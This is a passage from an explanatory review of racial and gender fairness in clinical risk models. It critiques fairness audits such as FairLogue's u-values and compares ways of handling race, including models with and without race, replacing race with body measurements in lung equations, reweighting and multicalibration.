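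| Drug | Patients with a bleed | Best AUROC | Important groups of covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citalopram | 9.1% | 0.698 | Previous bleeds |
| Escitalopram | 6.0% | 0.656 | Health literacy |
| Fluoxetine | 8.3% | 0.664 | Previous bleeds, socioeconomic variables |
| Paroxetine | 8.8% | 0.632 | Previous bleeds |
| Sertraline | 8.3% | 0.665 | Previous bleeds |
| All seven SSRIs | 9.6% | 0.688 | Previous bleeds, socioeconomic variables |

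These AUROCs are modest. The best model for all seven drugs detected 58% of the patients who bled and wrongly flagged 29% of those who did not, so only about one in six flagged patients had a bleed.

The most surprising result was that removing anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen from the models made little difference, even though earlier research found that taking them with an SSRI raises the risk of bleeding in the gut. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to incomplete records, since patients often use several clinics and pharmacies. Americans can also buy ibuprofen without a prescription, and those purchases don't appear in hospital records.

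The way the researchers coded other medicines may have added to the problem. They recorded each one as the share of the follow-up period during which the patient took it alongside the antidepressant. Two weeks of ibuprofen count as 50% for someone who bled after four weeks and 4% for someone followed for a year. A doctor writing the first prescription could not know this figure, because it depends on what happens afterwards.

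Socioeconomic variables may therefore have mattered partly because the medical covariates were of poor quality. Low income could indicate untreated illness or painkillers no doctor knew about, or it could affect whether a bleed reached the records. Income was missing for about 12% of entries in the combined data, and the researchers filled such gaps with the median or most common value.

Removing race and ethnicity did not change AUROC enough to count as important by the researchers' standard for any drug. This is weak evidence that race had no effect on the predictions, because the test used only AUROC and the socioeconomic variables could stand in for race.

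### Predicting stroke in atrial fibrillation

The stroke model has far fewer inputs. Gao, Mar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*, started with the items in CHA2DS2-VASc and its simpler predecessor, CHADS2, which give each item a fixed number of points. They trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, to predict a stroke within two years. This raised the AUROC from about 0.70 for the original scores to more than 0.80.

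Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce racial disparities. They chose the model's settings using a more representative sample of patients and a criterion that took racial disparity into account, then set a separate threshold for flagging patients in each racial group. The model does not use race to calculate a patient's score, but race can still affect whether the patient is flagged, because two patients with the same score can fall on different sides of their groups' thresholds.

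The re-analysis describes the thresholds as maximising Youden's *J*, which is the share of cases flagged minus the share of non-cases flagged. Maximising *J* in each group does not equalise error rates. A threshold that flags 80% of cases and 30% of non-cases has a *J* of 0.5, and so does one that flags 65% of cases and 15% of non-cases.

### The two models rebuilt

In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) rebuilt both models with a newer release of the All of Us data. Their bleeding study differs enough from the original that its results apply to a new model rather than the original one.

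| | Original study | Re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs | Seven | Four (citalopram, escitalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline) |
| Patients | 10,362 | 12,850 |
| Bleeds counted | Any while the patient was taking the drug | Those within 90 days of exposure |
| Patients with a bleed | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| AUROC | 0.632 to 0.698 (best model for each drug or combination) | 0.556 to 0.798 (LightGBM), 0.751 to 0.818 (random forest) |

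A shorter period leaves less time for bleeds, which probably explains most of the fall in the event rate. The shorter period may also make bleeds easier to predict, but the large rise in AUROC could equally come from differences in how the two teams prepared the data.

For the bleeding models, the gaps between groups in the share of patients flagged and in the false positive rate were small for every drug. The gaps in the share of true cases flagged (the detection rate) were much larger for several drugs. Small false positive gaps are not very reassuring, because in every group the models flagged few of the patients who did not bleed. Souligne and Subbian make the same point and suggest that detection rates are more informative when the outcome is rare.

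The stroke study had 11,160 patients, 977 of whom had a stroke within two years. Souligne and Subbian trained the model on patients from six states, where 9% of patients were Black and 7.1% had a stroke. They tested it on patients from five other states, where 28% were Black and 14.8% had a stroke. The rebuilt model had an AUROC of 0.759, lower than the original's. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups, in percentage points.

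| | By race | By gender | By race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients flagged | 13.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Share of non-cases flagged | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| Share of true cases flagged | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

A racial gap of 13 points in who gets flagged is substantial if doctors use the flag to decide whom to offer a blood thinner, although Souligne and Subbian describe these gaps as minimal or relatively low. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance. Randomly reassigning race labels among the 679 Black and 1,704 White test patients would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points.

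The published gaps are absolute values, so they do not show which group the model flagged more often. They imply, however, that this group also had more recorded strokes. The model detected strokes about equally well in both groups, and the difference in false positives explains only about 9 points of the 13-point gap in flag rates. The rest must come from a stroke rate that was higher in the group flagged more often, probably by around 10 percentage points. That group was plausibly Black patients, who had more strokes than White patients among the veterans described earlier.

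Part of the gap in flags may therefore reflect a real difference in risk. Among those veterans, the difference in stroke rates shrank as Essien and colleagues adjusted for more factors, and they suggest that doctors, hospitals and socioeconomic conditions contribute to that difference.

It is also unclear which correction kept the detection rates similar, because the rebuilt model used both the fairness criterion and the separate thresholds. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested corrections singly and in combination, and found that their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

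### Race and gender combined

The audit's software, FairLogue, compares groups defined by two or more characteristics at once, such as Black women and White men. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" and argued that the discrimination Black women face is more than the sum of racism and sexism. Similarly, a model can perform poorly for Black women, for example, even if it performs adequately for Black people overall and for women overall.

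*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) introduced the software using, as the example, a model that predicts whether patients with newly diagnosed glaucoma will need surgery within six months. The model had an AUROC of 0.709.

| | Share of true cases flagged | Share of non-cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 45% | 32% |
| Black women | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 72% | 43% |
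| All White patients | 61% | 30% |
| All Black patients | 69% | 40% |

The model detected a far larger share of cases in White women than in White men, but a slightly smaller share in Black women than in Black men. The gap in detection was 8 points by race alone and 17 by gender alone, but the largest gap between groups defined by both was 33 points. An auditor who looked only at race would conclude that the model worked slightly worse for White patients, and would miss how much worse it worked for White men than for White women.

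Both papers emphasise that gaps are larger between combined groups, such as those defined by both race and sex. The detection rate for all White patients is a weighted average of the rates for White women and White men, so it must lie between them. As long as the audit includes every combined group, splitting the groups therefore either widens the largest gap or leaves it unchanged, even if the model treats everyone alike.

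Chance widens the gap further, because smaller groups have noisier rates. The gap in stroke detection was 9.4 points across the four groups defined by race and gender together, compared with 1.8 points by race and 3.2 by gender. This larger gap could reflect chance rather than a hidden disparity, because the test set had only 353 strokes. If they were spread evenly across the four groups and the model were equally good at detecting them in each, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of roughly 10 points.

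The bleeding data are even sparser. About a quarter of the 481 Black patients on citalopram were probably men. If these men bled at the average rate, only about six had a bleed, and detecting one more would raise their detection rate by 17 percentage points. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, point out that most methods of measuring fairness work only for relatively large groups, although the groups that face discrimination are often small.

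### How the u-value works

An auditor therefore needs to know whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) devised the u-value for this purpose in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate each group's error rates as they would be if nobody had received treatment. Doctors often treat the patients a model flags, and successful treatment can make a correct flag look like a false positive. The method therefore uses untreated patients and gives more weight to those who resemble treated ones.
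2. Calculate the difference in error rates between every pair of groups, and summarise the differences by their average, maximum or variance.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the patients at random, leaving everything else unchanged, and calculate the same summary. Repeat this many times. The results show how large the gaps would be if group membership had nothing to do with the errors.
4. Choose a tolerance, such as 10 percentage points. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the observed summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than the tolerance.

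Suppose nobody receives treatment, and a model flags 2 of 5 true cases in a small group and 12 of 20 in a large one, a gap of 20 percentage points. When an auditor shuffles the labels among the 25 cases, the gap falls below 10 points only if the small group gets exactly three of the 14 flagged cases. This happens in 38% of shuffles, so the u-value is 0.38. With 100 times as many cases and the same detection rates, shuffling would almost never produce a gap of 10 points or more, and the u-value would be close to 1.

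An ordinary test calculates its p-value by assuming that a model is fair, so an auditor with little data will usually find no significant unfairness. The u-value is calculated by assuming that the unfairness exceeds the tolerance, and only a low u-value counts as evidence against this. A u-value of 0.38 is too high to show that the unfairness is within the tolerance, but it doesn't show that the unfairness exceeds it either.

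Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model that one US health system used to decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to specialised hospitals. They compared six groups defined by age and race among 3,519 patients, with a tolerance of 10 points. The u-values for the average and maximum gaps were high. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, though each age group also showed racial differences.

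### How FairLogue changed the calculation

In this original method, "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened to the patients without treatment. Each group's error rates are estimated from that group's own members. Wastvedt and colleagues deliberately did not ask what would have happened if a patient had belonged to another race, because the causal assumptions this requires are hard to justify for a social category.

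FairLogue includes a version of the original method, but the audits of the glaucoma, bleeding and stroke models used a new one that needs no treatment variable. It takes group membership itself as the thing that changes. Souligne and Subbian describe how it derives each group's error rates from estimated probabilities "over the observed covariate distribution". Written as a formula, the simplest form of this calculation gives group *g* the false negative rate

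Σ (1 − *S*ᵢ) × *m*(*g*, *x*ᵢ) / Σ *m*(*g*, *x*ᵢ)

*S*ᵢ is 1 if the model flags patient *i* and 0 otherwise. The term *m*(*g*, *x*ᵢ) is the estimated chance that someone with patient *i*'s covariates would have the outcome if they belonged to group *g*. Both sums run over all patients, whatever their actual group.

Every group's error rate therefore comes from the same patients, with the same covariates and flags. Only *m*, the estimated effect of group membership on the outcome with the covariates held fixed, can differ between groups. If that effect is zero, all groups have identical error rates and the u-value is zero, however differently the model treats their actual members.

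### A blind spot for proxies

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 20% of A and 60% of B have *X*. A model flags everyone who has *X*. In both groups, the recorded risk of a bleed is 20% for patients with *X* and 10% for those without it.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own members | | | |
| Share of patients flagged | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Share of recorded cases flagged | 33% | 75% | 42 points |
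| Both groups averaged over everyone's covariates | | | |
| Share of patients flagged | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Share of recorded cases flagged | 57% | 57% | 0 |

The original method would give a u-value of almost 1 for the gap in detection, because shuffling the labels would almost never produce a gap above 30 points. The new method gives zero because it removes the difference in *X* before comparing the groups, and *X* is the only reason the model treats them differently.

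A u-value near zero is compatible with bias that comes entirely through proxies. If *X* really doubles the risk of a bleed, the model may have good reason to flag more of group B. But the recorded data would be the same, and the u-value still zero, if the true risk were 20% for everyone and half of the bleeds in patients without *X* were never recorded. The model would then flag 20% of the patients who bleed in group A and 60% in group B, although the groups are equally at risk.

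The method can also miss a large effect of group membership. In the worked example from the second section, belonging to group B added 10 points of risk and *X* added 5. A model that flagged everyone with *X* would detect 27% of cases in group A and 65% in group B, a gap of 38 points. Averaging over everyone's covariates changes these figures to 50% and 45%. This gap of about 5 points is below the tolerance of 10, so the u-value would be zero with enough data.

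CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts who will develop atrial fibrillation, does not use sex, but its inputs include height and weight. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* found that, among people aged 65 to 74, the share classed as high risk differed by 33 percentage points between men and women. Some of this gap may be appropriate, since men develop the condition more often. But all of it comes through covariates other than sex, so averaging the score over the same covariate values for both sexes would reduce it to zero.

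The glaucoma audit probably shows the same effect. Its u-values were close to zero despite the 33-point gap in detection. If surgery was as common in the test set as in the whole cohort, shuffling the labels would usually produce a largest gap of 15 to 20 points. The observed gap would then exceed the shuffled one by more than 10 points in most shuffles, and the original method would have given a u-value well above 0.5.

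FairLogue offers a second version of the calculation that adds a model of who belongs to each group. This version helps when the outcome estimates are poor, but it has the same limitation because it still compares the groups over the same covariates.

Souligne and Subbian warn about part of this problem. They write that when group membership and the outcome are only weakly associated, u-values tend towards zero because the method has too little information, and that this is not evidence of fairness. They recommend reading u-values together with the ordinary gaps. The formula uses the association that remains after fixing the covariates, which weakens as the proxies carry more of the group differences.

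### Testing the explanation

In the re-analysis, the u-values for the stroke model were all close to zero at a tolerance of 10 points. Souligne and Subbian conclude that the observed gaps were comparable to those expected under random group membership, and that they probably arise from relationships among covariates rather than from "direct model discrimination".

The 10-point tolerance alone could explain the low u-values for the gaps in error rates. The largest gap in stroke detection was 9.4 points, so it could not exceed any shuffled gap by more than 10. The largest gap in false positives was 10.3 points, so a shuffled gap of 0.3 points would bring the excess down to the tolerance. Even the original method would have given u-values of about zero. The u-value also covers only error rates, so it leaves out the largest gap, which was 13.8 points in the share of patients flagged.

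The results for the bleeding models were less reassuring. The u-values for false positives were zero, but those for the average gap in false negatives ranged from 0.14 to 0.315, and those for the maximum gap were higher for every drug except sertraline. By the usual 5% standard, values of 0.14 or more do not rule out unfairness above the tolerance. Souligne and Subbian rightly report a modest disparity in false negatives, but their summary of "minimal" unfairness tends to obscure it.

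They also note that the groups' confidence intervals overlapped substantially. With so few bleeds, this overlap would be expected even if the model was worse at detecting bleeds in some groups.

Chance can also produce a gap that might be attributed to covariates. If a gap is no larger than random labels would produce, comorbidities and income aren't needed to explain it. Chance is a good explanation for the combined gap in stroke detection and a possible one for many of the gaps in the bleeding models. It cannot explain the racial gap in who gets flagged for stroke, which needs another cause.

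Covariates are a plausible cause of the gaps, but Souligne and Subbian did not remove or change any comorbidity, prescription or socioeconomic variable to see whether a gap narrowed. The stroke model does not use income or insurance as inputs, so they could affect its predictions only through recorded illnesses or age.

The audit also cannot rule out a direct effect of race. The original bleeding models included race as an input. The stroke model uses a different threshold for each group, which could have created some of the gap in flags or hidden part of a larger one. If the gap appeared only after the thresholds were applied, group membership would be its direct cause.

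Souligne and Subbian acknowledge that their method assumes the covariates capture the relationship between group membership and risk, and that a misspecified model could distort the results. If one group's bleeds are missing from the records more often, as in the under-recording example above, the risk estimates the method starts from will be wrong.

### Finding the responsible covariates

An auditor can find out which covariates cause a gap by changing them and measuring how the gap changes. For the stroke model, a natural first step is to replace the separate thresholds with a single one and recalculate the gaps, since any change is due to the thresholds. The auditor can then keep the model fixed and give one group the other's distribution of a covariate, such as high blood pressure.

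The order of the changes matters when covariates interact. Suppose a model flags anyone who has a particular comorbidity, a low income or both, and that the comorbidity and income are unrelated within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the comorbidity | 20% | 40% |
| Have a low income | 20% | 50% |
| Flagged | 36% | 70% |
| Flagged if B had A's comorbidity rate | | 60% |
| Flagged if B had A's income distribution | | 52% |

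Changing the comorbidity rate alone closes 10 points of the 34-point gap, and changing income alone closes 18. The remaining 6 points close only when both change, because the model still flags a patient with both risk factors if only one is removed. A common way to divide these points is to average each covariate's effect over the two possible orders of change. The comorbidity closes 10 points if changed first and 16 if changed second, so its share is 13 points. Income closes 18 points if changed first and 24 if changed second, so its share is 21. These shares are called Shapley values.

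This method suits the stroke model well because the model has only a few inputs. The result could contain large effects in opposite directions, like those of comorbidities and age on the veterans' CHA2DS2-VASc scores. The bleeding models have up to 88 covariates, so it would make more sense to change whole groups of variables together, and Goyal and colleagues have already defined suitable groups. With a small change, their removal test could measure the gaps between demographic groups as well as the AUROC after each removal.

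Changing covariates separately can create impossible patients, such as someone diagnosed with a bleeding disorder who has no history of bleeding. An auditor can reduce this problem by drawing a whole group of covariates from one real patient, and by matching patients on age and the other covariates.

To explain a gap in detection, the auditor should make these changes only among patients who had the outcome. A covariate can be much more common in one group overall but equally common in both groups among patients who bled. It would then contribute to the difference between groups in the share of all patients flagged, but not in the share of true cases flagged.

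The result would show which covariates the model relies on when it treats the groups differently, but not whether the difference is justified. If income accounted for most of a gap in the bleeding model, reviewers would still need to read a sample of charts from richer and poorer patients, including patients with no recorded bleed, and count the bleeds the codes had missed in each group.

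## Removing, adding and replacing variables

Once an audit has traced a gap to particular covariates, the developer can remove them, add others, or keep the inputs and correct the predictions. These changes don't fix a bad label, which the developer has to replace, for example by predicting illness instead of health costs. Deleting one obvious proxy achieves little because the remaining covariates carry much the same information, so most of the debate concerns race itself.

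### Models with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of handling race in a model that helps doctors decide how closely to monitor patients after surgery. The study used records from 4,230 patients in southern California. One model left out race and ethnicity, and another included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The table shows the results when doctors flag everyone with a predicted three-year risk of recurrence of at least 5%.

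| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
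| Net benefit, model without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, model with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

The model without race was well calibrated overall, but its calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, so it underestimated risk for high-risk Black patients and overestimated it for low-risk ones. Including race reduced the slope to 1.09. The AUROC was 0.75 with or without race.

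With race included, the model flagged more patients in the three groups with higher recurrence rates. It missed fewer of their recurrences but raised more false alarms, and the largest gap between groups in false-alarm rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Some of the improvements are tiny. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the fall in the share missed from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to roughly one patient.

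Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number. In the notation of the first section, with *t* as the risk threshold, it is

*T* − *F* × [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

A 5% threshold implies that missing one recurrence is as bad as monitoring 19 people unnecessarily. At this threshold, including race slightly increased the model's net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients and slightly reduced it for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than either model. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. Their calibration results support this better than their net benefit results do.

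They also tried letting the effect of every covariate differ by race and fitting a separate model for each group. Both approaches lowered the AUROC for Hispanic and Asian patients from 0.72 to 0.68. Only about 60 Asian patients had a recurrence, too few to estimate a separate effect for every covariate.

Adding race to a model that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital made it miss more admissions among Black and Hispanic patients. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained neural networks with and without race on data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital. With race included, the share of admissions detected fell from 53.5% to 43.2% in Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% in Hispanic patients, but rose from 64.7% to 65.4% in White patients. The overall AUROC barely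 changed (0.838 without race, 0.839 with it).

The change was not visible in the model's overall accuracy. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it but raised about 774 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy rose slightly. Shuffling the race labels before prediction removed most of the shifts in predicted risk, which confirms that the race input caused them.

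The cancer and admission results are consistent, because adding race moves predictions towards each group's recorded rate. Recurrence was more common in the minority groups, so their scores rose. Admission was less common in Black patients (28.6%) and Hispanic patients (25.0%) than in White patients (43.4%), so their scores fell. The lower scores are more accurate if Black and Hispanic patients needed admission less often, but if doctors sent home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been White, the model learned to reproduce that bias. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is correct. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better used to check such models than as an input.

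### Race as a correction for missing information

Those who favour including race see it as a summary of risks that the other covariates miss, such as those from years of poor housing or worse medical care. Including race can also compensate for poor records, as it did in Zink and colleagues' cancer model, where family history was a less reliable predictor for Black participants. Supporters do not interpret the race coefficient as a biological effect, and they argue that removing it causes the largest underestimates for the patients with the most unmeasured risk.

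*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* argues for keeping race in a model of 6,940 patients from one health system in and around Pennsylvania. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a related condition. The researchers estimate that removing race would lower the predicted risk of an average Black patient by about 3 percentage points. They reject the Social Deprivation Index as a substitute because an area's average can be wrong for an individual.

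The 3-point figure probably exaggerates the harm. It comes from deleting the race coefficient and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, but a developer who dropped race would refit the model. Because 59% of the patients were Black, refitting would raise the model's baseline and offset more than half of the difference. Predicted risk would then be about 1 point too low for Black patients and between 1 and 2 points too high for other patients. The race effect is also uncertain. After adjustment for the other covariates, Black patients had 11% higher odds of an event, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 27% higher. Most of the 15-point gap in event rates therefore reaches the predictions through age, blood pressure, medicines and the type of drug used.

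The choice of variables was not purely statistical either. A simplified model keeps Black race but drops Hispanic ethnicity on the grounds that it had no meaningful association with the outcome. Yet Hispanic patients had 25% lower odds of an event, a larger difference than for race, though there were only 295 of them and the estimate was imprecise.

The model also omits cholesterol, kidney function and blood sugar, because too many patients had no test results. If these differ by race, the race term partly substitutes for blood tests that a doctor could order.

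Critics object that race is too crude for this purpose. A single coefficient adjusts risk equally for a recent immigrant from Nigeria and for someone whose family has lived in Philadelphia for two centuries, although their unmeasured risks may be very different. It also adjusts risk for affluent patients who never had the poor housing or care that it is meant to represent. If doctors take the coefficient as a biological fact, they may stop looking for causes they could treat.

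A race term is also easier to defend when the label is reliable. Cancer recurrence is a more reliable label than hospital admission, which depends more on doctors' choices. For either label, a direct measure of whatever race stands in for would be better, if developers could find one.

### Replacing race with body measurements

*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ARC for finding such measures. The paper applies ARC to lung function tests, which compare the volume of air a patient breathes out with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

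Many older equations also adjusted for race, because Black adults' lung volumes are on average 10–15% smaller than those of White adults. This adjustment can change a diagnosis. Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3.0 litres. That is 75% of the predicted volume if the prediction is 4.0 litres, but 86% if a race adjustment lowers the prediction to 3.5 litres. A doctor who investigates anything below 80% would investigate the unadjusted result but not the adjusted one.

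ARC has five steps:

1. Assemble data on reference populations, in this case people with healthy lungs.
2. Choose variables that could plausibly affect the outcome.
3. Add these variables to a model that contains race, and measure how much each one shrinks the race coefficient.
4. Build models that use the most informative variables instead of race.
5. Compare them with models that use race, both in the original population and in a different one.

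The researchers built their models with UK Biobank data and tested them in both UK Biobank and a US national health survey. The two sources together covered 159,893 people aged 40 to 80. The table gives the results for Black adults.

| | UK Biobank | US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in lung volume from White adults of the same age and sex | −871 ml | −687 ml |
| Share of this difference explained by standing height | 17% | 5% |
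| Further share explained by sitting height | 8% | 26% |
| Average error of a model with age, sex and height | 0.75 litres | 0.62 litres |
| Average error after adding sitting height | 0.68 litres | 0.55 litres |
| Average error after also adding waist size | 0.65 litres | 0.47 litres |
| Further reduction in error from adding race | 40% | 1% |

Sitting height matters because two people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths, and a shorter trunk leaves less room for the lungs. ARC found that sitting height and waist size made race almost redundant in the US survey, but in UK Biobank adding race still removed 40% of the remaining error for Black participants. The two measurements can therefore partly replace race, to a degree that depends on the population.

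The results also support the complaint that race categories are crude. When the researchers applied the British models to Americans, adding race to the version with both body measurements increased the average error by 7% for Asian participants and 36% for Hispanic participants. UK Biobank has no Hispanic category, so the model treated Hispanic Americans as "Other", a category made up of different groups in Britain.

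Immigration status, a social variable, transferred just as badly. Adding it to the body measurements reduced the error for Black participants in UK Biobank from 0.65 to 0.51 litres but raised the error for Hispanic Americans from 0.38 to 0.55 litres.

Income, education and exposure to smoke or dust explained almost none of the racial difference once the model included height and sitting height. Without the body measurements, social variables explained 6–8% of the difference in UK Biobank and 10–38% in the US survey. Social conditions may still matter, because childhood poverty can stunt growth. Body measurements may therefore already reflect that poverty, while an adult's current income may not.

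The main objection to the new equation is that it can predict healthy people's lung volumes accurately and still diagnose disease poorly. If polluted air has reduced the lung volumes of a whole group, an equation that predicts those smaller volumes will treat the damage as normal. Using waist size creates a similar problem, because a patient who gains weight may get a lower predicted volume and so appear healthier. Shah and colleagues recommend testing such equations against symptoms, hospital stays and deaths.

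### Changing the training data or the training

A developer can also keep the covariates and weaken their connection with group membership. One method is to reweight the training records, as Mosteiro and colleagues did for their model of benzodiazepine use. A patient in group *g* with outcome *y* gets the weight

P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g* and *y*)

In the invented table in the first section, 160 of 1,000 patients in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B had the outcome. Weighting each case by 1.28 in group A and 0.82 in group B would make each group count as 205 cases in training.

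The Disparate Impact Remover instead shifts each group's covariate values towards a common distribution, keeping the order of patients within the group. With full correction, a patient whose blood pressure is higher than that of 80% of their own group gets the same value as a patient at the same percentile in any other group.

Adversarial training adds a second model while the risk model is being fitted. The second model predicts each patient's group from the risk model's predictions, and the risk model is penalized when the second model predicts well. The developer sets the size of the penalty, and a larger one usually makes the risk model less accurate.

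All three methods weaken real differences in risk as well as false ones. If group B's 25% risk is real, reweighting makes the model underestimate it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025), a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, warns that such methods can obscure group-specific characteristics and thereby reduce both accuracy and usefulness.

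Reducing one gap can also widen another. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used US records from 2015 to 2019 to predict which outpatients would stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. Its models overestimated this risk for Black patients. Reweighting, constraints during training and separate thresholds narrowed particular gaps, but often raised error rates in other groups or lowered overall accuracy.

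### Correcting the predictions

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs to match the observed rates without changing the model itself. Recalibrating for all patients together may not help every group equally. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) used Platt scaling, which applies one formula to every prediction. Overall calibration improved, but the differences in calibration between groups grew, particularly by sex and by the level of housing instability in an area.

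The study measured these differences as ratios, which can get worse even when predictions improve for every group. Suppose a model overestimates risk by 5 points in one group and 4 in another. Subtracting 4.2 points from everyone leaves errors of 0.8 and 0.2 points. Both errors are smaller, but the first is now four times the second, up from 1.25 times. Recalibrating each group separately avoids this if each group has enough patients.

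Multicalibration extends separate recalibration to many overlapping groups, such as women, Black patients and Black women. The algorithm sorts each group into bands of predicted risk and finds a band where the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than a set tolerance. It corrects the predictions in that band and repeats the process until the difference is within the tolerance in every sizeable band.

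Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested the method with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. They used 160,016 visits to the Boston hospital from the admission study above and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital.

| Average calibration error across groups defined by race and gender together | Adult hospital | Children's hospital |
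|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Correcting for race and gender separately | 7.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Correcting for their combinations | 6.5 points | 8.0 points |

The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value, so the improvement came with almost no loss of ranking accuracy. But the remaining errors are far above the tolerance. The algorithm enforces the tolerance only on its training data, and estimates for small groups are also noisy when researchers test the result on new patients.

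Lett and colleagues also trained models to reduce the false negative rate in whichever group had the highest, while keeping overall accuracy high. This avoids closing a gap just by making predictions worse for the better-served group. The average false negative rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the adult hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital.

Multicalibration has two drawbacks in this setting. It makes predictions match recorded admissions in every group, so if doctors admit Black patients too rarely, the predictions will reproduce that bias. The hospital also has to know each patient's race to apply the corrections, which brings race back into a model that may have left it out on principle.

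Separate thresholds, which the stroke model used, have the same requirement. Treating patients with equal predicted risks differently because of their race is hard to justify if the predictions are accurate. If one group's scores are too low, a lower threshold for that group can offset the error, but correcting the scores would also give its members a more accurate estimate of their risk.

### A heart failure model before and after mitigation

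In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) added social variables to a model and then tried three ways of reducing its disparities. They studied 6,207 patients admitted to University of Florida hospitals with heart failure between 2016 and 2022. The heart pumped weakly in 4,790 of these patients, while in the other 1,417 it pumped normally but had other faults, such as not filling properly. The models predicted death or another admission for heart failure within six months.

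Software extracted details such as patients' education, work, living conditions and money problems from doctors' notes. The researchers also added 968 variables describing each patient's county. The table shows the AUROC of their main model, a logistic regression.

| Covariates | Normal pumping | Weak pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical only | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| Clinical and personal social details | 0.581 | 0.649 |
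| Clinical, personal and county variables | 0.603 | 0.641 |

The gains from the full set of social variables were 0.017 and 0.004. Personal details slightly worsened predictions for the first type of heart failure, and county variables did so for the second. Yeh and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for these differences, and with only about 283 test patients for the first type, they could easily be due to chance. Financial difficulty was still among the three most influential covariates in both models. It may have added little accuracy because it overlaps with other covariates, such as earlier hospital visits.

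County variables may have added so little because a county is an even cruder unit than a zip code. The researchers also had no measure of how accurately the software had read the notes.

The researchers measured fairness by dividing one group's false negative rate by another's. Among patients whose hearts pumped normally, the ratio of Black to White patients was 0.78, meaning the model missed Black patients' events about 22% less often than White patients'. Among those whose hearts pumped weakly, the ratio of Hispanic to White patients was 1.22, so the model missed Hispanic patients' events 22% more often. The researchers regard ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as acceptable, so only the first gap, which favoured Black patients, was too large.

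The Disparate Impact Remover moved the first ratio from 0.78 to 0.87, and adversarial training moved the second from 1.22 to 0.99. The third method, Calibrated Equalized Odds, adjusts predictions separately by group to bring error rates closer together while preserving calibration. All three methods narrowed the gaps but lowered the AUROC.

The ratio can move closer to 1 without anyone getting better care. If the original model missed 50% of White patients' events and 39% of Black patients', a new model could reach a ratio of about 0.87 by missing 44% of Black patients' events and still missing 50% of White patients'. The original gap may not have been an error, because a calibrated model usually misses a smaller share of cases in a group with higher risk, as in the first section's table. To judge the correction, a hospital would need each group's false negative rate, false alarms and calibration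 before and after it.

### When nobody has recorded race

Many of these methods require data on race, which some organisations do not have. A common substitute in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or White, and a neighbourhood contains 3% of a state's Black residents and 1% of its White residents. Someone with that surname who lives there has three-to-one odds, or a 75% chance, of being Black. Auditors then usually assign each person to their most likely group.

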